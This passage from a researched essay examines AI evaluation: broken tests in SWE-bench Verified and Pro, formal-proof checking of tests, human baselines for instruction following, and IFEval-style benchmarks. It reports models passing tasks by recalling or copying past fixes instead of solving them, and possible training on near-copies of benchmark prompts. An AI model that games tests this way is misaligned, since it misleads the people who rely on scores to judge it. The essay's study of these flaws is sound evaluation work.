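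In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests for Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. The original change behind one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests check for all three even though the description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

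The 59.4% figure comes from 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more bad tests, so it is not an estimate for all 500. If the other 362 problems were all fine, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That share still matters for the top systems, because a system that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Some models passed flawed problems anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. Having seen the answers lowers a model's *r* in the formula, so if two models are equally good at fixing bugs, the one with the better memory of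 this software scores higher. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July. Over eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter first flagged 286 of those tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the results exclude any broken tasks among them.

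This audit also counted false acceptances, where tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers picked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents, which suggests that it is easy to overlook. A model can still pass a broken task. One that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that were found broken through the agents' route. Those passes may include false acceptances, lucky guesses about what the tests required, and cases where the model had seen the original fix.

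Better tests wouldn't solve every problem with SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied fix repairs the bug, so the tests correctly accept it, but the score lacks task validity because a model can pass by copying.

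### Testing the tests with formal proofs

Putting six engineers on every problem is slow, so *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) automates the search for bad tests. It looks for tests that any program following the description would fail.

One example comes from the web framework Django, which should print the year 1 as "0001". A corrupted test requires "001" instead. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification that pads every year to four digits. Separately, the model translates the test into a formal requirement that the output be "001". It then writes connector code that feeds the test's input into the specification and compares the result with the requirement. Finally, Lean, a programming language that can check proofs, confirms that the specification and the requirement conflict.

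For their main experiment, Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests in 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict their descriptions. They ran the system on these tasks six times, using four models. It detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts, or 62%. Most of the rest ended without a verdict, often because the connector could link only some of the tests to the specification.

They also examined 99 cases where the system gave a wrong verdict. The connector caused 69% of these errors, an incorrect or overly narrow specification caused 20%, and the translation of the tests caused 8%. None came from Lean's checking of the proof. So the hard part was making sure that two formal texts were about the same thing. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description doesn't mention, so "inconclusive" is the right answer.

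An expert read 60 of the system's proofs and found that 52 represented the task faithfully. One other proof reached the correct verdict without comparing the specification with what the test required.

Biyani and Dvijotham stress that their system, SpecGuard, wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the conflicted tasks when using GPT-5.6 Sol, against 39.8% for the same model acting as a judge with five votes. This comparison is accurate but a little flattering, because the judge caught slightly more conflicts (60.2% against 57.0%) and raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3% against 6.0%). SpecGuard wrongly cleared fewer tasks because it returned "inconclusive" for 34.9% of them, which the judge never did. An inconclusive result is better than clearing a bad test, but someone still has to look at those tasks. Of 22 real conflicts from recent software projects, SpecGuard found nine, cleared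 one and reached no conclusion on twelve.

### What repairs cost

The easiest repair is to make a checker accept more forms of a correct result. After a pilot audit, Anand and Chattaraj changed their rules to ignore capital letters in headings, accept any bullet symbol and strip optional code markers around structured data. These changes flipped 8.0% of the verdicts on the same responses. When each prompt contained a single instruction, the three models they tested scored within about half a point of one another, so a rule about bullet symbols could easily affect a score more than the choice of model. IFEval, a widely used instruction-following benchmark, reports both a strict and a loose score.

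Looser rules cause more false acceptances. Suppose they cut *r* to 0.05 for both A and B but raise *a* to 0.10. A then scores 0.610 and B scores 0.627, which is the right order. But C, which solves nothing, now scores 0.10 instead of 0.05.

Another repair is to add an independent checker, much as Bercovich imagines two experts each writing one. Suppose both checkers have *r* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.05, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring a pass from both cuts false acceptances to 0.25% but raises false rejections to 19%. Accepting a pass from either cuts false rejections to 1% but raises false acceptances to almost 10%. Sending disagreements to a person is usually better, though it takes that person's time. Two language models trained on similar text will probably share many errors, so a second model judge may add less than this calculation suggests.

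Running an extra checker can be cheap. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard cost an average of 26 cents a task and the five-vote judge 84 cents. Acting on the results has a bigger drawback, because a tester who held back every task with a flagged or inconclusive SpecGuard result would stop roughly 24% of the unaltered tasks along with about 92% of the conflicted ones.

Human audits take the most labour. The 2024 review of SWE-bench involved about 5,100 separate assessments and still left the flaws that OpenAI found two years later. Small audits take less work, but they prove less than they seem to. Once the title bug no longer affected the results, 18 of the 19 rules that Anand and Chattaraj checked agreed with human marks every time, on samples of 15 to 31 responses. A rule that is wrong 18% of the time would still make no errors on 15 responses about one time in twenty. Anand and Chattaraj argue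 that any remaining bias cancels out when they compare models. It does so only if the rules make the same errors on every model, and B's "9 a.m." is enough to break that condition.

An audit also needs people to judge each case before they see the checker's answer. People marked the catalogue judge on a form that displayed its verdict, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this may have biased their marks towards that verdict. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had the engineers reach their own view of each task before they read the automated analysis.

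## How often do people fail to follow instructions, and where should the pass mark lie?

Testers use people's judgement to audit their checkers, and many also use people's scores to judge whether a machine's score is good. A *human baseline* is the score of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. If a model follows 80% of the instructions on a test, we can use a baseline to see whether people do better.

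People fail to do what an instruction asks often enough to make this yardstick harder to use. Psychologists have measured these failures for years, mostly because careless answers spoil their experiments, and the rates below run from about 7% to 68%.

### Measured failure rates

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, tested a question designed to catch people who don't read instructions. It looks like an ordinary survey question about sport, with a paragraph of text above a list of activities. The paragraph tells readers to ignore the list and instead write "I read the instructions" in the paper version, or click on the title in the computer version. They also tried a much shorter question, which tells people to click on a small blue circle and ignore a numbered scale.

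Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, hid six checks in a personality questionnaire of about 300 items. The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Three checks were instructions such as "Please leave this item blank". The other three were absurd statements such as "I eat cement occasionally", which workers failed by agreeing.

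In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020), published psychology researchers read about an invented study and then answered two questions about the text: whether they were familiar with the researcher in the story, and whether the story mentioned a study plan made in advance.

The instructions on medicine labels matter more than those in surveys. Davis and colleagues (2006) asked patients at three American clinics serving mostly poor people to explain the labels of five common drugs. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* gives the main results.

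| Study | People | Incentive or setting | Task | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | 336 students interested in studying psychology | Interest in the subject | Write a phrase instead of ticking a sport | 17.5% |
| Same | 87 students and school pupils without that interest | No supervision | Same | 28.7% |
| Same | 57 students without that interest | Supervision | Same | 14.0% |
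| Same | 213 people at New York University | $10 or course credit | Click on a title instead of a sport | 46% |
| Same | Over 1,000 students | Not stated | Click on a blue circle | About 7% |
| Brühlmann and colleagues | 812 online workers | $1.82 for about 15 minutes | Pass all six checks | 37.1% to 48%, depending on the warning they saw |
| Field and colleagues | 654 psychology researchers | Unpaid | Answer two questions about a text | 68% |
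| Davis and colleagues | 395 English-speaking patients | Interview | Explain five medicine labels | 46.3% |

Averaging these figures would make no sense because the tasks give people different numbers of chances to slip. In Brühlmann and colleagues' study, 44% of workers missed at least one of six checks, but the reported counts imply that they missed the average check only about 14% of the time. These workers were probably also more careless than most, since the researchers deliberately left off the website's filters for workers with good records. They cite other estimates of careless answering online as low as 3%.

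The 68% figure for researchers probably reflects the questions more than the people. Each participant saw one of six randomly assigned versions of the text, and the failure rate ran from 30% to 89% depending on the version. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the difference must come mostly from the text and the questions. In the version with the lowest failure rate, the right answer to both questions was "no", which someone could give without reading anything. Field and colleagues suspect that their wording was too complicated, or that readers had forgotten the relevant sentence by the time they reached the questions.

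### Four causes of failure

We can't tell from a failure rate why people failed. An assistant who sends the tenant a reply with a comma in it may have missed the ban on commas, thought it applied to something else, tried and failed to avoid them, or decided that the sentence was clearer with one. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and only some reflect badly on the assistant's intelligence.

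Most people who failed the sports question did so because they didn't read the instructions. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the trap at the start of the survey and made anyone who failed try again. Of 144 people, 50 failed at first. Of those, 35 passed on the second try, and the other 15 needed three to five tries. So all 50 could follow the instructions, although a few may have passed by trial and error.

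A later question gives better evidence that they had started to read. It asked how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. For half of the participants the soda came from a fancy resort, and for the other half it came from a run-down grocery store. The two versions differ by only a few words, so a difference in the prices offered shows that people were reading. When nobody had to retry the trap, people who passed it offered about a dollar more for the resort's soda, while the offers of those who failed did not differ reliably. After the forced retries, people who had failed at first offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else.

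Threats are a weaker remedy. Brühlmann and colleagues warned one group of workers that they would lose their pay for careless answers, and 48.0% missed at least one check, compared with 45.0% of a group that saw no warning. In a third group, which had to type out the warning, 37.1% did. But the groups did not differ significantly in the number of checks missed. More people also dropped out when they had to type the warning, leaving 229 in that group compared with 289 in the group without a warning, so some of the careless workers may have left.

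People who read instructions can still misunderstand them. Even among the patients with adequate literacy, 37.7% misunderstood at least one of the five labels. Lin's *Tips from Other Journals* also summarises the finding that patients who can read a label may still be unable to take the medicine properly. A patient can repeat "take two tablets twice daily" word for word and then count out two pills for the day instead of four. The label's wording is partly to blame, since patients understand "2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening" much more often than "two tablets by mouth twice daily".

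The label study can't fully separate misunderstanding from inability. MDedge's *low literacy limits label comprehension* reports Dean Schillinger's written criticism that Davis and colleagues had not accounted for eyesight or cognitive function, either of which could make a label hard to follow. The study also didn't check what patients did with their own medicine at home.

Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, came across misunderstanding by accident while testing whether classic laboratory results would also appear with online workers. In one task, people saw eight simple objects one at a time, sorted each into category A or B, and learned the hidden rule from feedback. The rule depended on either a single feature, such as colour, or a complicated combination of features. Online workers learned the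 one-feature rule about as quickly as laboratory participants. On most of the harder rules, laboratory participants were wrong less than 10% of the time by the fifteenth round, while online workers levelled off at about 20%.

Workers paid $2 plus up to $2.50 for correct answers did not have significantly different error rates from workers paid $0.75. The higher pay did attract workers faster, and it cut the share who gave up from about 25% to 11%.

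Crump and colleagues then noticed from the workers' comments that some thought the rule changed between rounds. They added a quiz on the instructions, with questions such as "Will the rule change on each block?", and sent workers back to the instructions until they got every answer right. Results for two of the four rules they retested came close to the laboratory's, but the other two were still harder for the online workers. This suggests that misunderstanding had caused part of the gap. The evidence is weaker because the researchers also changed the objects and didn't run a group with the new objects and no quiz. They say pilot data suggested that the objects weren't the main cause.

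*Inability* is the cause of failure when someone has read an instruction, understood it and tried to follow it. Some workers may have been unable to find the hardest rule in fifteen rounds even if they understood the task. Many constraints in instruction-following tests are hard for people in this way. Nearly everyone would find it difficult to write 300 words without the letter "e", or exactly 137 words without a word counter.

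*Deliberate departure from the letter* means understanding the words and choosing to do something else, whether out of mischief or good judgement. Presumably a few of the workers who agreed that "I can teleport across time and space" were joking. But an assistant who reads that the tenant's kitchen smells of gas should give the emergency number even if that takes a fourth sentence. Webson and colleagues (2023) found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and still did the underlying task well.

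The sports question itself is a doubtful case. Someone who sees a list of sports under a question about sports and ticks "tennis" has given the kind of answer such pages nearly always require. Skimming the text above a question is a sensible habit for anyone who fills in many forms, and people who do it here fail the trap question.

A tester can often find out why people failed to follow instructions by changing one condition at a time. If the failures disappear when people have to reread the instructions, those people hadn't read them properly the first time. If a quiz or clearer wording removes the failures, people had misunderstood. If more time or practice removes them, the task was too hard under the original conditions. To find out whether people departed from the instructions deliberately, the tester usually has to ask them why they did it.

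### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists describe this difference using Noam Chomsky's terms *competence*, what a person or system is able to do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, the 50 people who failed the sports question and passed it minutes later already had the competence when they failed it.

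The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that many comparisons test people and machines under different conditions and then treat the difference in results as a difference in ability. In one of his examples, an image-recognition program confidently applies a label such as "armadillo" to images that look like television static to people. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "static", while people are free to say it. When experimenters gave people the program's labels and asked which one it had chosen, people guessed correctly more often than chance.

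A model receives the full text of an instruction and isn't distracted while reading it, but a paid worker may be on the two-hundredth item of a survey and doing something else at the same time. If the worker fails and the model succeeds, the model has performed better, but we have learned little about whether the worker could have followed the instruction. A matched comparison would give both the same text, the same number of attempts and the same tools. If the model may write out a draft and check it, the person should have time and paper to do so too.

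People often use this argument too generously, because they can explain away any failure by claiming that the person could have succeeded if they had tried. The claim carries little weight unless someone changes the conditions and the failure goes away. That happened with the forced retries on the sports question, but not with higher pay on the category rules. The argument can also be made in favour of machines. A model that breaks a word limit, but keeps to it when asked to count again, has failed in performance in much the same sense.

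Attention checks change how people behave afterwards. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, cite an experiment in which people who had just passed a trap question spent longer on later reasoning problems and answered them more reflectively. Such questions may also make people wary or annoyed. If a baseline test starts with a trap question, people will therefore be on their guard and will probably follow instructions better than they would at work.

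The right test conditions depend on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether people *can* follow ten constraints at once, it makes sense to remove every distraction and allow several attempts. But a property manager deciding whether a program should answer her tenants needs to know how well her human assistant does on an ordinary Friday afternoon.

### Constantin on people who are not concentrating

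Inattention might be a small nuisance for testers, or it might undermine the idea that people are the model of general intelligence. Sarah Constantin argued for something close to the second view in her 2019 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-2, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*.

Constantin found that GPT-2's sample texts looked normal when she skimmed them, and she noticed the nonsense only when she concentrated. In a fake press release about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. In a fantasy scene, morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for mistakes.

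Constantin then extends the point from reading to speaking and writing. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who marked student essays for eighteen years and thought that most students mainly learn which words go together, so they write convincingly until they meet an exam question that the usual associations lead them to answer wrongly. Similarly, when Constantin interviewed job applicants, nearly all of them seemed bright in conversation, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. She concludes that if intelligence includes the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense, then producing a style that fools a casual reader does not require intelligence. In a reply to a comment, she adds that unfocused people are probably doing something very similar to what a bot does.

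Her evidence is stronger for readers than for writers. Her test of the GPT-2 samples shows that people who skim can't tell sense from nonsense, which fits well with the result on the sports question. It doesn't show that people who write without concentrating produce nonsense like GPT-2's four-horned unicorns. One commenter objected that GPT-2 seemed incoherent in a way that even careless human writing online rarely is.

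Another commenter suggested that most people have an informal understanding of how things work and treat mathematics as a skill for special occasions. On this view, an applicant who can't do the probability problem might still reason well about whether a tenant is telling the truth. Constantin answered that she had only meant basic skills such as adding fractions, which she expects any college-educated person to have encountered.

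A more general objection relies on the distinction between competence and performance. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* claims that nearly everyone has general intelligence and that the brain's limited computing power restricts how well it works. On this view, someone who isn't concentrating has an ability they aren't using, just as a French speaker still knows French while asleep. The title of Constantin's essay denies that such people are general intelligences, which seems too strong. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* goes further than Constantin and holds that humans are very far from general intelligence, partly because they solve many problems only when someone presents them in a form that is easy to understand. The medicine labels are a fair example, though people who need a clear label can still have considerable general ability.

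The practical part of Constantin's argument still holds despite these objections. A tester sees only the work, and fluent work from someone who isn't concentrating is poor evidence of what else they can do. Her view of machines has held up less well. In 2019 she thought explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, but recent models repair most of the software bugs in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. Careful readers in 2026 can no longer count on finding errors like the extra horns in machine-written text.

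### What people do and what the words require

All this makes it hard to use people as the standard of correctness. If a response is correct when it is what people would do, then an error becomes correct once enough people make it. If most patients counted out two pills a day for "two tablets twice daily", two would be the right number, and a pharmacist who counted out four would be wrong. Kripke's man who always forgets to carry when adding raises the same problem.

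If a correct response is instead what the words require, most people may fail. In the study, 68% of the psychology researchers gave at least one answer that was counted as a failure. When so many careful readers fail, the instruction may be at fault. Words get their meaning from how people use them, so a reading that almost nobody shares is unlikely to be right.

We can probably tell a mistake from an unclear instruction by how people react to correction. The participants who ticked a sport could see what the paragraph had asked for once they read it properly, and a patient who sees the pills laid out by morning and evening will usually agree that there should be four. Their first responses were mistakes by their own standards. If people reread an instruction carefully and still disagree about it, the instruction is unclear, and a test shouldn't have a single right answer for it.

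This still leaves open how well a system has to do. In the discussion under *General intelligence test*, an essay about testing machines for general intelligence, one commenter compares people in a Turing test to the control rats in a drug trial, which can't fail because they only show what normal looks like. That is right when people serve as a comparison group. If 40% of them break a word limit, that is a finding about people, and it would be odd to exclude them for it. But the comparison group doesn't determine what the instruction means, just as the control rats don't determine whether the drug is safe, so a response over the limit still breaks the instruction.

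In the same discussion, one commenter prefers an average person to a gifted one as the standard for human-level intelligence, and notes that Turing-test questions that educated people find easy would baffle a barely literate goatherd. Others worry about setting the standard so high that individual people can't meet it.

### Four pass marks

Testers could set the pass mark at four obvious levels: the average person's performance, the best person's performance, expert consensus, or full compliance. Expert consensus means that most of a panel of experts accept the system's responses, and full compliance means that every response does everything the instruction asks.

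A simple calculation shows how far apart these are. Suppose an instruction has ten constraints, and a person meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So a person who is right 95% of the time on each constraint fails four instructions out of ten. Now give the same instruction to ten such people. The chance that all of them fail is about $0.40^{10}$, or roughly 1 in 10,000, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

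$$1-(1-0.95^{10})^{10} \approx 0.9999$$

On a test of 100 such instructions, the ten people, who are all equally reliable, would complete about 60 each on average, and the luckiest would typically complete about 67. Nearly every instruction would be completed by at least one of them, so it would be true to say that "humans can do 100% of these tasks", even though none of the ten would score close to 100.

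Experts make mistakes too, so even their consensus can be wrong. Suppose three experts independently mark each of ten constraints, each mark is right 95% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is then right 99.3% of the time on a single constraint, and a flawless response passes all ten about 93% of the time.

| Pass mark | Score on the 100 invented tasks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
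| Average person | About 60 | Falls when the people are careless |
| Best of ten people | About 67 | Depends partly on luck and rises with the number of people |
| Expert consensus | A flawless system would get about 93 | Experts can share the same mistake |
| Full compliance | 100 | Needs a specification of everything the instruction asks |

The assumption of independence greatly affects the estimated share of people who meet every constraint. If one person in twenty reads nothing and fails everything, while the other nineteen are perfect, each constraint still has a 95% success rate, but 95% of people meet all ten. If nobody breaks more than one constraint, only 50% do. Real people are somewhere in between. With Brühlmann and colleagues' average miss rate of about 14%, only 39% of workers would pass all six checks if errors were independent. The actual figure was 56%, because a minority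 of workers accounted for many of the misses.

The same gap between pass marks appears in a real benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025. The solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Human test-takers averaged 60%, and every puzzle was solved by at least two people. A system that scored 75% would pass if the mark were the average person's score, but fail if it had to solve every puzzle that people had solved.

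The second fact reflects a condition the organisers set for including a puzzle, to make sure that none was impossible or hopelessly ambiguous. It doesn't mean that humans score 100%, because the condition is easy to meet with enough people. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 99.8% of the time. The condition is a good check that capable solvers can do the puzzles, which is the "if" half of task validity, but the 60% average is a better guide to what a person sitting the test would score.

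The choice between these pass marks should depend on what the test is for. The average human score is enough to support a claim that a system does as well as ordinary people, provided the report describes those people. Pharmacy software that reads medicine labels should have to comply fully, perhaps with a small stated error rate. Neither the average patient nor the best one is a sensible standard for it, since software that misread as many labels as the pharmacy's customers do would be dangerous.

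A single mark can also hide large differences between abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes a common "linear model" in which every intelligent being has a place on one scale, with humans as the main benchmark. Instruction following fits such a scale badly, because a program can count commas better than any person and still be worse than most people at noticing that a tenant is frightened. The program could therefore match the average person's total score without having similar abilities.

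### Baselines for instruction-following benchmarks

IFEval and IFBench, the two best-known benchmarks of this kind, reported scores for models but not for people, and their successors do not seem to have an established human baseline either. So when a model meets every constraint in 80% of IFEval's instructions, nobody can say with confidence whether an office worker would do better or worse. The survey results can't settle this. They show that people often miss a single easy instruction, but people writing a reply under several constraints know that the constraints are the point of the exercise and may read them much more carefully.

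*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 existing baselines and sets out what a usable one would require. Wei and colleagues ask testers to say which population the baseline represents and to recruit enough people from it to support the comparison. People and models should face the same items under comparable instructions and conditions. Testers should report the uncertainty in both the human and model scores, and give enough detail about recruitment, pay and quality control for others to judge the baseline.

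It can be hard to tell whom a sample represents. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) examined records of over 100,000 studies on Mechanical Turk and found that the most active 5.7% of workers had done 42.2% of the jobs. Many researchers admit only workers who have finished at least 100 jobs and had 95% of their work approved, and the first rule alone excludes about 35% of workers. A baseline that followed this practice would mostly describe a few thousand people who regularly take tests for pay. They have seen many trap questions before, and experienced workers also score higher on a well-known test of trick problems. They might therefore represent skilled people well but the public poorly.

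The property manager could get a baseline for her boiler instruction by hiring 200 office workers who answer letters as part of their jobs and paying each to write one reply to a different tenant. They would have the same instructions as the model and ten minutes to write. She could use a short quiz beforehand to find out who had misunderstood the constraints, though she should keep those people's replies and report the results with and without them. The quiz would also make everyone more alert, so she might give it to only half the workers and compare the two groups.

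If 60% of the replies met every constraint, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the office workers from a model that scores 80%, but not from one that scores 64%. Getting ten replies from each of 20 workers would be easier and give the same total, but the margin would probably be wider, because a worker who misunderstands "use no commas" would make the same mistake in all ten replies.

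## What do instruction-following benchmarks measure?

IFEval has no human baseline, so the only way to interpret a score is to look at how the test works. Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released it in 2023, and developers now commonly publish a score for each new model. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types, and a short program checks each type. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Others ask for a limerick without commas, a résumé in four sections, or a Korean explanation of the difference between a levee and an embankment.

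All 25 instruction types concern the form of the response. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that IFEval does not assess whether the response fulfils the request. So 400 words about carburettors would pass the sleep prompt, and a false statement about levees would pass the other prompt if it were in Korean. A program can pass some prompts without reading them.

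### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where the response meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met. Each has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions without the first line, without the last line and without the asterisks that mark bold text, and a pass on any version counts.

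An invented test has two prompts. One is the boiler instruction, with its three constraints, and the other asks for a joke in lower-case letters. The model gets the joke right. For the boiler prompt, it writes "Sure, here is a reply:" on its own line, followed by the good reply without commas. The comma after "Sure" breaks one of the test's four constraints, but loose scoring deletes that line, so the violation no longer counts.

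| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Instruction-level | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Loose scoring is sensible here if the manager copies only the reply into her message to the tenant. But loose scoring would also pass a reply that ended with "Kind regards, Anna" on its own line, and the tenant would receive the comma. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 report the strict prompt-level score, the hardest of the four. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on that measure.

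### New constraints and reworded prompts

A model might score 95.9% because it is good at following formal constraints, or because it has practiced these 25 a lot. Developers train models on constraints that a program can check, because this feedback takes little effort to get. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench in 2025, with 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. They also used separate constraints for training and testing. One test constraint requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next.

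Scores on IFBench are much lower. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on it. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 51.0% at the prompt level under strict scoring and 55.0% under loose scoring. The smallest, Qwen3.5 4B, scored 28.3% and 33.3%. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so these figures understate what they can do. Qwen3.5 27B beat Qwen3.6 27B under strict scoring (44.0% to 43.3%) but lost under loose scoring (44.7% to 45.7%), although gaps this small mean little on 300 prompts.

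Models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval, perhaps because they overfit to IFEval's constraints or because IFBench's are harder. Starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one, an IFBench constraint, takes more care than adding a postscript, an IFEval constraint. A better test for overfitting would keep the same types of constraint and change their details.

Dong and colleagues did this for all 541 prompts. They had a language model write nine variants of each prompt, three by each of these methods:

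- *Rephrasing* keeps the task and the constraints but changes the wording, so "write a blog post" becomes "write a blog-style article".
- *Adding a distractor* puts in another constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker ignores.
- *Reconfiguring* changes the constraint or the task. "At least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", for example, while a prompt that requires the data format JSON keeps that requirement and gets a new subject.

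Another language model, with access to the code of IFEval's checkers, filtered out faulty variants. In one trial it caught 898 of 900 variants that contained deliberate errors. A model being tested got credit for a prompt only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

| Model | Passes the original | Passes all ten | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
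| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106 version) | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Performance fell least for GPT-5 among the 46 models, and least for Llama 3.3 70B among the open ones. It fell most for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model.

Some of the 61.8% fall would be expected even if rewording had no effect, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each variant, independently of the others, it would pass all ten 66% of the time, which is below its actual rate. Dong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving four models each prompt ten times without changes. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten repeats for 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten variants. For the other three models, the gap was between 12 and 18 points. So the changes matter, though much of the effect probably comes from the distractors and reconfigured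 constraints. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of prompts, and the original and all three distractors for 86.5%.

Qwen3-8B failed many prompts when a word limit changed only slightly, from "at most 600" to "at most 610". The size of the drop also depended on the type of constraint. Averaged over six models, the score for adding a title fell from 99.1% to 96.0%, while the score for writing everything in capital letters fell from 79.7% to 38.7%.

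Training on similar prompts raises the score. After 200 training steps on further variants of IFEval's prompts, Qwen2.5-7B passed all ten variants for over 45% of prompts, up from about 35%. Training on general instructions made it slightly worse. A tester therefore can't tell from the score whether a model was trained on similar prompts or is good at following instructions in general, though this doesn't prove that any particular developer has trained on near-copies of IFEval.

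Dong and colleagues list 49 faulty prompts from the original set that they revised, mostly because the checker depended on something the prompt didn't mention, such as the answer being in English. Six were impossible to satisfy, including one that required the model to repeat the request word for word, commas included, and use no commas. In five others, the prompt and the checker contradicted each other. For example, one prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker passed only responses with fewer than six. A model that followed the prompts exactly would fail all eleven, so it could score at most 98% on the original set.

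### Judges, rubrics and exact procedures

Other benchmarks, such as FollowBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, use a language model to mark some or all of the response so that they can cover matters such as tone. ProcBench (Fujisawa and colleagues, 2024) instead uses tasks that don't require judgement.

| Benchmark | What the tasks are like | How testers mark them | What they leave unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
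| FollowBench (2024) | 820 instructions about content, situation, style, format or examples, with constraints added one at a time up to five | GPT-4 judges the open-ended constraints | What happens beyond five constraints |
| ComplexBench (2024) | 1,150 instructions whose constraints apply together, in sequence or only under some condition | A language model checks separate requirements | Constraints that arrive later in a conversation |
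| AdvancedIF (2025) | Prompts written by people, including conversations and standing instructions | A language model answers yes/no questions written by people | Anything the question writers left out |
| ProcBench (2024) | A problem together with every step for solving it | A program compares the model's steps and result with the right ones | Whether the model could work out what to do without the steps |

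A rubric can cover part of a request that a word count would miss. In one task that Xu and colleagues built from AdvancedIF, a user asks for the Twitter hashtags that are popular in June 2024. Under its standing instructions, the model's knowledge of trends ends in early 2023, and it should admit this when asked about anything later. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the right playful tone and added an emoji, but it presented its advice as "the absolute latest playbook". It passed five of the six rubric questions and failed the one about admitting what it didn't know.

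But the score then depends on the judge. When Xu and colleagues gave the same responses to three model judges, a system's score varied by 7.1 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.0% of the tasks when it judged its own responses and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 judged them. The judges ranked the 14 systems almost identically, so the scores are useful for comparing systems under one judge, but the 82.0% is not a reliable measure of the share of tasks Claude completed.

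ProcBench avoids this problem because each step has one right result. A task might give a string of letters and a list of edits to make in order, and the model must write the string after every edit. This is a good test of whether a model can carry out a long list of steps without a mistake, but the task leaves the model nothing to decide, so it doesn't test whether the model can work out what a frightened tenant needs to hear.

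### Many constraints at once

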